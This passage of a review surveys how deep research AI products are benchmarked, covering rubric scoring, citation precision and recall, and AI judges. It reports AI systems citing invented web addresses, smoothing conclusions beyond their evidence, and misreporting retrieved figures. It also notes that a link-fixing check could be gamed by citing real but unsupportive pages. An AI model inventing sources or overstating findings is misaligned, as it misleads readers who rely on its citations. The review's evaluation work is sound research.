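Du and colleagues added the reference because judges that saw one report at a time gave nearly every report high marks. The judge agreed with experts about which of two reports was better in 71.3% of cases with the reference and 66.6% without it. Removing all the task-specific weights lowered agreement only slightly, to 71.1%.

All the reference reports came from the April 2025 version of Gemini Deep Research, which then took first place with reports that Du and colleagues collected at the end of that month. Its score of just under 50 is about what a system should get when its reports are compared with its own. The judge was also a Gemini model. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that this sort of evaluation is circular.

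The criteria come from the task, which limits the reference's influence, but the reference still affects the score through the formula. If Gemini's report on congestion charges had earned 5 instead of 8, perhaps because it skipped Stockholm's trial, the same rival report would have scored 59 instead of 47. Rivals therefore gain most on the topics that Gemini handled badly in April 2025.

The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* still used those references in September 2026. Reusing them helps make scores from different years comparable. But a report with the latest New York traffic figures is now compared with one written before those figures were available, and a score of 50 means matching a product that is well over a year old.

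### Counting the citations

RACE does not score citations. Software removes the links and the reference list before the judge sees a report, because long or complicated citations can distort the judge's scores. A separate method, FACT, evaluates the citations. It extracts each statement with the URL it cites, merges duplicates, and fetches each page. A cheaper Gemini model then checks whether the page supports the statement.

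Citation accuracy, a form of citation precision, is the share of a report's statement–address pairs in which the page supports the statement, averaged over the tasks. Effective citations is the average number of supported pairs per task. Suppose 30 of the congestion report's 40 pairs are supported, as are 9 of the 10 pairs in the same system's report on another task. The system's citation accuracy is the average of 75% and 90%, which is 82.5%, and it has 39 / 2 = 19.5 effective citations. A report without citations gets an accuracy of zero.

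| Product, spring 2025 | Citation accuracy | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |

Gemini has by far the most effective citations, but its accuracy implies that an average report had about 25 bad citations, compared with about three for Perplexity. A link picked at random is more likely to be good in a Perplexity report. Counting effective citations also favors systems that cite many small facts, whether or not the user needs them. Neither the count nor the accuracy covers claims without links.

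Developers can leave FACT out. The LongCat team did, so its DeepResearch Bench scores don't reflect the accuracy of its citations at all.

### Marking against a list of criteria

A benchmark that uses a rubric doesn't need a reference report, but someone has to write the rubric. The score is usually calculated like the rubric rewards used in training. Benchmarks differ mainly in who writes the criteria and where those criteria come from.

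People wrote all the prompts and criteria in ResearchRubrics. Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, had one person draft a prompt and its criteria, a second suggest changes until both were happy, and a third review the result independently. This took over 2,800 hours. The researchers call these people experts, meaning they had a strong technical background and some familiarity with the subject, but weren't necessarily specialists in it.

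Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5, and those with a weight of 4 or 5 in either direction are mandatory. Here are two invented reports on the congestion request:

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States how traffic changed in all three cities | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that the figures count different vehicles | 4 | Yes | No |
| Uses the year when Stockholm's charge was off as evidence | 3 | No | Yes |
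| States how long each scheme has run | 2 | No | No |
| Puts the figures in a table | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **9/15 = 60%** | **9/15 = 60%** |

Report B misses a mandatory criterion, so its reader may well compare London's count of cars with Stockholm's count of vehicles. Report A only lacks detail. Sharma and colleagues also note that a score of 60% can mean either a dangerous gap or a lack of polish. Partial credit makes scores even harder to interpret. If Report B mentioned that London's figure counts only cars but didn't explain why this matters, a judge that gives half marks would raise its score to 11/15, or 73%.

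Gemini's product scored highest, with 67.7% when the judge could give half marks and 61.5% when it couldn't. Between 45% and 50% of the failures were in synthesis and in implicit requirements, which a well-informed reader would expect a report to meet without being asked. Most of the mandatory criteria that the systems missed concerned explicit requests and synthesis, so some of the failures were substantive.

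Sharma and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the human criteria with more explanation and examples. Agreement between the AI judges and human graders fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. Short examples written by people raised agreement slightly. The extra wording probably changed the meaning of the criteria.

For *DRACO*, Perplexity's researchers sampled 1,000 requests from September and October 2025 in which the user had reacted badly to an answer. A language model then removed personal details and made the requests longer and more precise. For example, a rough note about the market for industrial automation became a four-part assignment on Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, with named companies and a list of preferred sources. The topics come from real users, but few users write requests this detailed.

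A specialist typically spent 45 to 60 minutes drafting each rubric in conversation with an AI model, and a second specialist revised it. Perplexity's own product then attempted the task. If it scored above 90%, the rubric went back for another round of revision. This happened with about 45% of the tasks. No criterion adds more than 20 points, but dangerous medical advice can subtract 500, which would cancel most or all of the points available in a typical medical task.

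Perplexity's product, running on Claude Opus 4.6, came first with 70.5%. The same Claude model with ordinary search tools got 59.8%, and Gemini's product got 59.0%. Perplexity also made the benchmark, which is a reason for suspicion, although it chose requests that had gone badly for its product and rewrote rubrics that were too easy for it, which should have worked against it. Its product scored 90.3% on presentation but 67.9% on factual accuracy and 64.6% on citations. The totals also depend on the judge, since the same system got only 50.4% when GPT-5.2 graded it.

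*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) grades every report on the same 101 criteria, which were derived from 80 professional standards for reports in fields from medicine to history. To create its 50 tasks, specialists took questions from Humanity's Last Exam, removed anything that gave away the answer, and turned the questions into requests for a report.

A fixed list of criteria makes scores comparable across tasks, but criteria that apply to every report don't specify what a good report on a particular topic contains. The specialists therefore wrote guidance for each task, listing the content they expected. The correlation between the AI judges' scores and human ratings was 0.67 without the criteria, 0.62 with the 101 criteria alone, and 0.75 with both the criteria and the guidance.

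DEER also checks claims that have no citation of their own, which matters because conclusions are the sentences least likely to have one. In the congestion report, "Stockholm therefore has the best evidence" might have no link but depend on two earlier sentences that do. A language model identifies those sentences, and the software checks the claim against their sources.

The results are a little embarrassing for research products. These are some of DEER's marks out of ten:

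| System | Meeting the request | Analysis | Integrity of information | Average of all seven dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no web search | 5.57 | 6.18 | 2.11 | 5.88 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 5.57 | 6.08 | 5.63 | 6.67 |
| OpenAI deep research | 4.67 | 5.29 | 7.14 | 6.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 4.71 | 5.37 | 6.01 | 6.42 |

The research products had much better evidence than GPT-5 without the web, but their analysis was worse. Han and colleagues suggest that a lot of outside material can make the argument less clear. It may also be that the tasks come from exam questions on established knowledge, which a strong model can write about from memory. The average gives each dimension the same weight, so format and ethics, where nearly every system scored above 7, count as much as analysis.

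*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from published articles by experts and drops the Gemini references used in the first DeepResearch Bench. Most of the first benchmark's team also worked on this version. Software extracted small, checkable points from the articles, and people then revised them, with more than 400 hours of expert review. Each task has about 70 criteria, covering recall of information, analysis and presentation. The systems may not consult the original article, so they have to rediscover its findings. The highest score on Mercor's leaderboard for the benchmark, which uses 130 of the 132 tasks, is 56.1%.

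In effect, the article becomes a new reference report, split into criteria. It is a better reference than an AI product's output from April 2025, but it still reflects its author's interests. If the author of the article on congestion charges cared mostly about bus speeds, a dozen criteria might be about bus speeds, and a report that concentrated on traffic counts would fail them all.

For *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) first surveyed users about what they would ask a research agent. Specialists then wrote 100 questions, and OpenAI's and Gemini's research products suggested points that needed clarifying. GPT-5 broke each finished question into a checklist of criteria, which people reviewed. Some questions ask for information up to the date of the test, so their correct answers change over time.

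The most interesting part is the marking. When a judge gave each report a single rating from 0 to 10, it agreed with people less than 60% of the time. Judges that had decided a report was good rarely went on to look for mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore use a different method for each quality:

| Quality | What the judge does | Example for the congestion report |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Answers yes or no to a checklist | Is there a figure for each city? |
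| Presentation | Checks for ten common faults | Does a paragraph appear twice? |
| Consistency | Looks for specific errors | London's fall is 18% in one section and 16% in another |
| Claims with a citation | Looks for specific errors | The Stockholm figure has no link |
| Depth of analysis | Chooses the better of two reports | Which one explains the differences between cities better? |

Another check tests whether the cited pages support the report's statements. The main finding across 17 systems was that most collect information well but analyse it poorly, which matches the failures reported in ResearchRubrics.

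The five benchmarks compare like this:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria | Who wrote the criteria | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 2,593 | People | 67.7% |
| DRACO | 100 | 3,934 | Specialists with an AI model's help | 70.5% |
| DEER | 50 | The same 101 for each task | Specialists, who added guidance for each task | 6.67 out of 10 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 132 | 9,430 | Software, from experts' articles, with human revision | 56.1% |
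| LiveResearchBench | 100 | A checklist for each task | GPT-5, with human checks | Below 74% |

The best scores can't be compared with one another, because the systems, judges, weights and dates all differ. Most are from 2025 or early 2026, so they don't show what current products can do.

Like the rubrics used in training, a benchmark's rubric can reward only what its writers thought of. Suppose one report includes the fact that London changed its method of counting cars halfway through the period, which would undermine the 18% figure. That may be the most valuable sentence in any of the reports, but it would earn no points unless a criterion covers it. Criteria also tend to test facts more than analysis. In DRACO, about half the criteria test facts and 22% test analysis, so a report that gives every city's figure without comparing them could still earn many points.

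Longer reports also tend to score higher. Sharma and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for Gemini's and OpenAI's products. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a longer report can cover more, but it makes adding another section a fairly safe strategy.

### Checking coverage of a body of knowledge

A rubric with 26 criteria can show that a report missed something, but not whether it skipped whole areas or covered them all thinly. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) measures these two problems separately and arranges its criteria in a tree taken from Wikipedia.

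Each tree starts with an article, such as the one on the Taiping Rebellion, the Cray-1 supercomputer or the Cunard Line. Software follows its links to other articles, then their links, up to three steps away. Claude Opus 4.8 chooses which links to keep, up to 50 from the first article and five from each later one. The trees average about 1,500 links.

Each case uses ten branches of a tree. Claude writes a research request that covers the branches' themes without naming the articles. It then writes one criterion for each link, which a report meets by covering the relationship between the two linked articles. The 48 starting articles span 24 subject areas and yield three cases each, for a total of 144 cases and 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per case. Gemini 2.5 Pro marks each criterion and gives no credit for partial coverage.

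To see how the scoring works, take a tiny invented tree about congestion charges, with two branches:

| Link | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion charges → London's scheme | No | Yes |
| London's scheme → the transport agency | No | No |
| London's scheme → exempt vehicles | No | No |
| Congestion charges → Stockholm's scheme | Yes | Yes |
| Stockholm's scheme → the trial | Yes | Yes |
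| Stockholm's scheme → the boundary count | Yes | No |

Both reports cover three of the six links. Report A covers Stockholm thoroughly and omits London, while Report B covers both cities in less detail.

**Breadth** is the average of the branch scores. Within a branch, the first link counts for 60% and the average of the links below it for 40%. Report A gets 1 for Stockholm and 0 for London, so its breadth is 0.50. Report B gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 for Stockholm and 0.6 for London, so its breadth is 0.70.

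**Depth** gives more weight to the branches that a report develops best. Each branch has the score

D = 0.25x + 0.75d × (0.75 + 0.25x)

where x is 1 if the report covers the link and 0 if it doesn't, and d is a weighted average of the depth scores below it. The best one has a weight of 1, the next 0.5, the next 0.25, and so on. If a report mentions Stockholm's trial but never the scheme it belonged to, x is 0 and the trial loses a quarter of its credit. The same weighting then combines the branches. Report A has a depth of 1 for Stockholm and 0 for London, which makes (1 + 0.5 × 0) / 1.5 = 0.67. Report B has 0.75 and 0.25, which makes (0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) / 1.5 = 0.58.

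**Overall coverage** is the geometric mean, the square root of breadth times depth:

- Report A: √(0.50 × 0.67) = 0.58
- Report B: √(0.70 × 0.58) = 0.64

A geometric mean gives a lopsided report a lower score than an ordinary average does. A report that scores 0.9 for breadth and 0.1 for depth has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3.

Scores from the tree method track expert judgment more closely than the share of criteria met. Three experts rated 72 reports, and the rank correlation with their overall ratings was 0.83 for the tree method and 0.60 for the simple share.

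Claude Opus 5 with web search came first among 16 systems, with a breadth of 53.09%, a depth of 61.91% and an overall coverage of 57.04%. Huang and colleagues calculate overall coverage as the geometric mean of breadth and depth for each case and then take the average, so it differs slightly from the geometric mean of the two figures above, 57.3%. Grok 4.5 was second with an overall coverage of 50.98%. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research was third with 49.45%, scoring higher than Grok on depth but lower on breadth.

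A better report may not score much higher than 57%. Four in five criteria are about links three steps from the starting article. The weights keep these criteria from outweighing breadth, but when a report covers a whole chain, the third step provides 56% of the depth credit. A report that covered all 306 links would be more like an encyclopedia than an answer to someone's question.

Using Wikipedia also favours topics that somebody has already organised. Huang and colleagues chose detailed starting articles with plenty of links, criteria that suit the Cunard Line better than a traffic scheme that is a few months old. Because the links represent relationships that Wikipedia already describes, the tree would leave out a comparison that no article makes, such as whether Stockholm's evidence is better than New York's.

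One result suggests that taking the criteria from Wikipedia affects the scores. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.53% with its own web search and 47.94% when it could search only a stored copy of Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two set-ups explore a topic. A simpler explanation is that the second set-up searched the source of the criteria. The set-ups also used different research procedures, so both explanations could be right.

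A coverage score also depends heavily on which model builds the tree. Because Claude built the trees and another Claude model won, Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, and retested four of the systems. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. All four systems scored 12 to 18 points lower than on the original cases.

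## Do the cited sources support what the reports say?

A report can cover every branch of a topic and still get its facts wrong. Readers are supposed to catch this by following the citations, and checking a citation involves four questions that are easy to run together:

- Does the source exist? The link might point to a page that nobody ever published.
- Does the source support the claim? A real page might give a different figure or be about something else.
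- Is the claim true? The page itself might be wrong or out of date.
- Does the claim have a citation at all?

A report can state a fact correctly but cite a page that doesn't exist, or cite a real page but get its contents wrong. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, gives an example of each. One report correctly stated that the software company Synopsys had acquired its rival Ansys for $35 billion, but the web address it cited had never existed. Another stated that the UK's competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The authority's own page on the case, which the report cited, gives the date as 3 November.

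### Citation precision and recall

Suppose a passage in the congestion report makes seven claims, and the newspaper has misprinted New York's traffic figure, which should be 7%. The traffic figures are invented, as before.

| Claim | Citation | Does the source support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London introduced its charge in 2003 | An address that never existed | No | Yes |
| Cars entering central London fell 18% over several years | Transport agency's page | Yes | Yes |
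| Stockholm first ran its charge as a trial | None | | Yes |
| Vehicles crossing the boundary of Stockholm's zone fell 20% | City report | No | Yes |
| Traffic rose again while Stockholm's charge was off | City report | Yes | Yes |
| Vehicles entering New York's zone fell 10% in the first few months | Newspaper | Yes | No |
| Stockholm therefore has the best evidence | None | | A judgment |

**Citation precision** is the share of citations that support their claims. Three of the five citations do, so precision is 60%. **Citation recall** is the share of claims that their own citations support. Three of the seven claims are supported, so recall is 43%. Both measures come from ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for text with citations, according to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026).

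Recall depends on how an evaluator treats the last claim, a conclusion with no page to cite. If the evaluator leaves it out, recall is three out of six, or 50%. *DEEPRUBRIC*'s training reward gives an uncited claim 0 if it is a factual statement that needs a source, and 1 if it is a summary or a step in the reasoning, so recall under that rule is four out of seven, or 57%. DEER tries to check whether uncited conclusions follow from the evidence, which none of the three versions does.

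Neither measure estimates how accurate the passage is. Five of its six factual claims (83%) are true. The only false one has a citation that passes, and the three factual claims that fail are all true.

Claims that combine sources cause another problem. Suppose the report adds that Stockholm's percentage fall was larger than London's, and cites both the journal article and the transport agency's page. Neither page contains both numbers, so an evaluator who checks each link separately would reject both, penalising the synthesis that people use these products for. *Wyvern* measures recall by checking the claim against all its cited pages together. For precision, it counts a citation if the page supports the claim by itself, or if the claim would lose its support without that page. Both links in the example pass.

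### Invented and dead links

The easiest thing to check is whether a source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in reports from DeepResearch Bench and looked up the broken ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It counted a broken link as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

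| Product, 2025 | Links per report | Stale | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113 | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 6.6% | 3.5% |

An average Gemini report therefore had about 15 invented links, and an average OpenAI report had one or two. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but the figures could be too high, because a real page that went offline before anyone archived it would count as invented.

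Dead links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program that tests links, and let three models use it to correct their own answers. GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the other two models also ended below 1%. However, the experiment measured only whether the links worked, so a model could do well by replacing an invented address with a real page that doesn't support the claim.

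### DeepTRACE: an audit of 2025 products

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, set out to measure whether sources support the answers. The audit grew out of an earlier study in which specialists in fields such as medicine and meteorology used AI search products and identified 16 common failures. The researchers turned these into eight measures that software can calculate:

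| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Whether an answer to a debate question gives only one side |
| Overconfident answer | Whether a one-sided answer is also as confident as possible |
| Relevant statements | Share of statements that help answer the question |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that no statement cites |
| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports |
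| Source necessity | Share of listed sources that the supported statements need |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement |
| Citation thoroughness | Accurate citations as a share of all the accurate citations the answer could have had |

Citation accuracy is the same as precision. "Unsupported statements" is more lenient than recall, because a statement passes if any source on the answer's list supports it. In the congestion passage, the 20% figure for Stockholm would pass if the journal article were anywhere on the list.

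The researchers collected 303 questions. Most were debate questions, and the specialists from the earlier study contributed the rest. The researchers ran the questions through the public websites of nine products and modes, including ordinary AI search, and published results as of 27 August 2025. Software split each answer into statements and downloaded the sources. GPT-5 then made around 80,000 judgments of whether a source supported a statement.

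| Deep research mode, August 2025 | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| You.com | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |

The paper summarises citation accuracy as ranging from 40% to 80%. The 40% seems to come from the text, which gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, while the results table gives 50.3%.

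Perplexity's 97.5% rate of unsupported statements covers only the relevant statements, which made up 22.5% of a typical answer, or about seven out of 30. It is also hard to reconcile with the other columns. At 0.2 citations per statement and 58% accuracy, an average answer had about six citations, three or four of them accurate. But if only 2.5% of the relevant statements had support, there was about one supported relevant statement in every six answers. Almost all the accurate citations would then have to belong to statements that GPT-5 had marked as irrelevant, which are supposed to be introductions and closing remarks without facts.

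GPT-5's results look odd too. It scored exactly 87.5% on relevant statements, source necessity and citation thoroughness, and 12.5% on unsupported statements. Four different measures, averaged over hundreds of answers, would rarely give scores that are either identical or add up to exactly 100%.

The method probably also overstates the problem, because GPT-5 compared each statement with one source at a time. A statement that needs two sources would count as unsupported. When people repeated 100 of the support judgments, their correlation with GPT-5's judgments was only 0.62.

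The audit is good evidence that the products of 2025 often cited pages that didn't support their statements, but weak evidence for the exact percentages. It also suggests that deep research modes didn't reliably support their statements better than ordinary search. OpenAI's deep research mode left 12.5% of statements unsupported, against 58.9% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. Perplexity's deep research mode did worse than its ordinary search, which left 31.6% unsupported. In a later version of the paper, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues attribute the gap between the two products partly to writing style. OpenAI's product wrote short statements and cited sources that directly supported them, while Perplexity's spread its citations over loosely related pages.

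### Newer models, similar problems

A comparable audit from 2026 tests newer models, though not the products built on them. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, who work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, ran 14 models in their own research agent on 130 questions. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it backed up the specific facts. These are five of the models:

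| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly all the links open, and most lead to a page about the right subject, but that page may not support the specific claim. Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim, so even a true claim fails if the page doesn't mention the fact. The true claim about Stockholm's 20% fall would fail because its link goes to the city report. GPT-5 Mini's 38.9% therefore doesn't mean that 61% of its claims were false.

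Some failures may also come from the method, because the agent's citation style affects the score. When a paragraph has one link at the end, the software applies it to every uncited sentence before it. If the congestion report discusses London and Stockholm in one paragraph and ends with a link to the journal article, the London sentence fails, though a human reader might say that it has no citation.

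Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls the agent could make. As it rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. They suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources, which fits the earlier finding that models recall a given fact less reliably as the context window fills up. The drop could also come partly from claims that combine several sources, since the software checks each link separately. In either case, people who pay extra for a mode that runs 160 searches may get less reliable citations.

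### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

A citation that only partly supports a claim is harder to detect than one that points to the wrong page. For example, the congestion report might conclude that congestion charges cut traffic by about a fifth and cite the London and Stockholm sources. Both pages contain a figure close to that, but one counts only cars, and the report's own New York source gives a reduction half as large.

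In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing. A smoothed claim has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. To find such claims, they extract a report's main conclusions and run two agents over everything it cites. One collects evidence for each conclusion, and the other looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then compares the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

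They tested seven systems, one of them a commercial deep research product, on questions from four benchmarks. The ranges below cover the four sets.

| System | Conclusions scored 3 or higher | Conclusions scored 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

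Gemini cited two to five times as many documents as the GPT models, which gave the sceptical agent more material to find objections in and could make the comparison unfair. But among reports from the same system, those with more documents scored hardly any worse, so the number of documents probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

It is also unclear why systems smooth. Singha Roy and colleagues suggest that reading too little is one cause, and point out that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. But Luna was one of the two systems that smoothed least, so it is a poor example for that explanation.

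### Real papers attached to the wrong claims

Medical citations are a good test of support because software can look up every paper in the PubMed database by its identifier. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) collects 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions. A model has to find papers and cite them correctly, because unsolved questions have no answer key whose source it could repeat.

Jeong checked the citations of three open-weight models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, each of which could use ten biomedical search tools. Of the 4,863 identifiers they cited, only 0.7% were fabricated. GLM-5.1 then also served as the judge, comparing 4,649 real references with the claims they were meant to support.

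| Model | References | Support the claim | Partly support it | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
| All three | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% |

In one case, a model wrote that a Covid vaccine's efficacy remained at about 91% and named the right trial. The figure was roughly correct, but the identifier it cited belonged to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine. Rao and colleagues' program would pass that citation. A careful reader would have to open the paper to notice the mismatch.

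The overall figures mostly describe DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 72% of the references. If each model counts equally, the share of wrong papers is 30%, though GLM-5.1's part of that average comes from only 97 references. The share of wrong papers also depends on the judge, at 15.9% when GLM-5.1 judged and 10.6% when Claude Opus 4.7 did. People without medical training who checked a sample also flagged fewer than GLM-5.1.

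Some of the many "partly" ratings probably arose because both judges read only titles and abstracts, so a correct detail from the body of a paper could look unsupported. Jeong repeated the check with the full text for 149 references and found that 16.1% were the wrong paper, so relying on abstracts doesn't seem to have inflated the wrong-paper category. These results aren't evidence about the commercial products, which use other models and search the whole web.

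Jeong found the same fault in "gold" answers that a model had written for each question. Almost all the papers they cite exist, but when a judge checked about 360 of the citations, roughly 74% didn't support the claim. Jeong therefore doesn't grade against those answers. Other benchmarks with model-written reference answers should probably check the citations first.

### Unsupported claims that are true

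The audits so far count a claim as a failure when no support for it is found in the system's own sources. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a financial benchmark from the company NashNova Research, adds a search for outside evidence. It has 230 questions from real requests and covers 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Most of these combinations are general agents, not deep research products.

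Software splits each answer into claims, and an auditing agent examines them in two stages. In the first, it looks for support in the trajectory, meaning the pages, data and calculations that the system obtained while working. The system's own reasoning doesn't count as support. In the second, the auditor decides whether the claim is true, and searches for more evidence where the trajectory isn't enough. There are four possible outcomes:

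| Support in the trajectory? | Outside evidence | Outcome | Congestion example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Grounded | New York's traffic fell 10%, as in the newspaper |
| No | Confirms it | Verified but ungrounded | London's charge began in 2003, from the model's memory |
| No | Settles nothing | Unverified | Most New York drivers switched to the subway |
| No | Contradicts it | Hallucinated | New York's traffic fell 12% |

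The outside evidence confirmed between 43% and 91% of the ungrounded claims, so counting every ungrounded claim as a hallucination would have produced that share of false alarms.

Such false alarms would distort comparisons between systems. For GPT-6 Astra, 14.78% of claims were true but ungrounded, and 0.9% of answers contained a hallucination. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in software called Pi, the figures were 1.48% and 41.7%. Counting every ungrounded claim as an error would penalise Astra about ten times as much as DeepSeek for true statements, even though far fewer of Astra's answers contained a hallucination.

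The program a model runs in affects grounding more than the model does. In a test of three models in three programs each, differences between programs explained 28.6% of the variation in true but ungrounded claims, and differences between models explained 8.8%. One reason may be that models look things up less often in some programs. Claude Opus 5.5 made no recorded tool calls for 56.5% of the questions in one program and for 5.7% in another.

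A true claim without a supporting source is still a defect in a deep research report, because the reader can't check it. It needs a source, whereas a false claim needs to be removed, but a recall score treats the two the same. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* shows how different the causes of errors can be in AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia. The lead agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of those were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as using a note that had no citation or leaving a source out of the report.

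### Grounded claims that are false

A report that repeats a newspaper's misprint is grounded but wrong. *AgenticFinBench* also counts a claim that repeats a faulty database result as grounded, because the error came from the source, not the model. The benchmark's hallucination rate therefore leaves out some false claims. The auditor still checks grounded claims against other evidence, and a confirmed error lowers the answer's quality score.

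An agent can find good evidence and still misreport it. Asked about the toy company Pop Mart, the Kimi K3 agent retrieved prices implying that the shares had fallen about 17% since the start of the year, then wrote that they had risen 16.6%. A link to that price data would work and be on topic, so a reader would catch the mistake only by comparing the numbers.

Checking whether a claim is true means looking for evidence the system didn't use. The auditor is instructed to reject a claim only if a source covering the same subject, period and scope contradicts it. In the congestion example, the drivers' association's 3% for all of Manhattan couldn't refute the newspaper's 10%, because the two figures cover different areas. A corrected figure for the same zone and months could, but without one the auditor would not reject the misprint.

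Financial experts who reviewed samples of the auditor's decisions agreed with 92.3% of its verdicts on grounding and 91.6% of its verdicts on truth, about as often as they agreed with one another. Financial claims often have an official record to check against, so agreement might be lower on questions without one, such as why traffic fell.

The audit also changed the ranking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi had the highest score when the judge used only the rubric, but it lost 7.58 points after the audit and dropped to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol, in a program called Codex CLI, lost 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first.

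Auditing every claim this way takes a lot of searching. In CompareDR, Wu and colleagues reduce the searching by verifying only claims that could change the judge's decision, starting with the cited pages and looking elsewhere if necessary. In the congestion passage, the New York figure would take priority over the year London's charge began, because an official comparing the three cities will rely on that figure.

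## Can an AI judge tell a good report from a flawed one?

Most of the scores and many of the citation checks described so far came from AI judges, so they are only as good as the judges' verdicts. Human marking is slow and expensive. For one collection of AI-written medical reviews, eight graduate students with a background in medicine or biology gave verdicts covering 30 research papers, at a cost of about 58,000 yuan (roughly $8,000), according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026). A benchmark that spans 22 fields needs experts in all of them, and needs them again whenever a product changes. An AI judge can mark a report on any subject within minutes.

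Researchers test whether an AI judge's marks are right by comparing its verdicts with those of experts, or by planting errors in reports and checking whether the judge lowers its score.

### Order, length, style and old knowledge

A judge can score one report at a time (pointwise) or choose the better of two (pairwise). The order of the two reports shouldn't affect a pairwise verdict. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they contradicted themselves by choosing the same position both times on 24% to 53% of the pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. Letting them answer "equal" and making them reflect on each criterion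 cut the inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65%.

The problem persists with longer texts. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 56% of pairs of medical reviews, though Kimi K2.6 did so on only 23%. Repeating the same test won't reveal the problem, because a judge that always picks the first report gives the same answer every time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judges and 541,000 judgments, found that high consistency between runs often masked severe position bias.

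Length is harder to separate from quality, since a longer text may be better. In Zarei and colleagues' test, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, but 57% when all the summaries had to meet the same length limit. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares answers with padded versions, and complete answers with cut-off ones. Three judges preferred the padded answers, while Claude leaned slightly against them. All four nearly always preferred the complete answer to the cut-off one, so a judge can penalise missing content and still reward padding.

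*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of AI judges choosing style over substance. DeepSeek-V3 preferred a report on a web protocol for its diagrams, code and clear headings, although its performance figures came from one blog and the shorter rival cited the official specification. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a report with no references over one with 40 because the first contained details such as "60.82% power reduction", although the judge had noted that the sources that report named might not be real.

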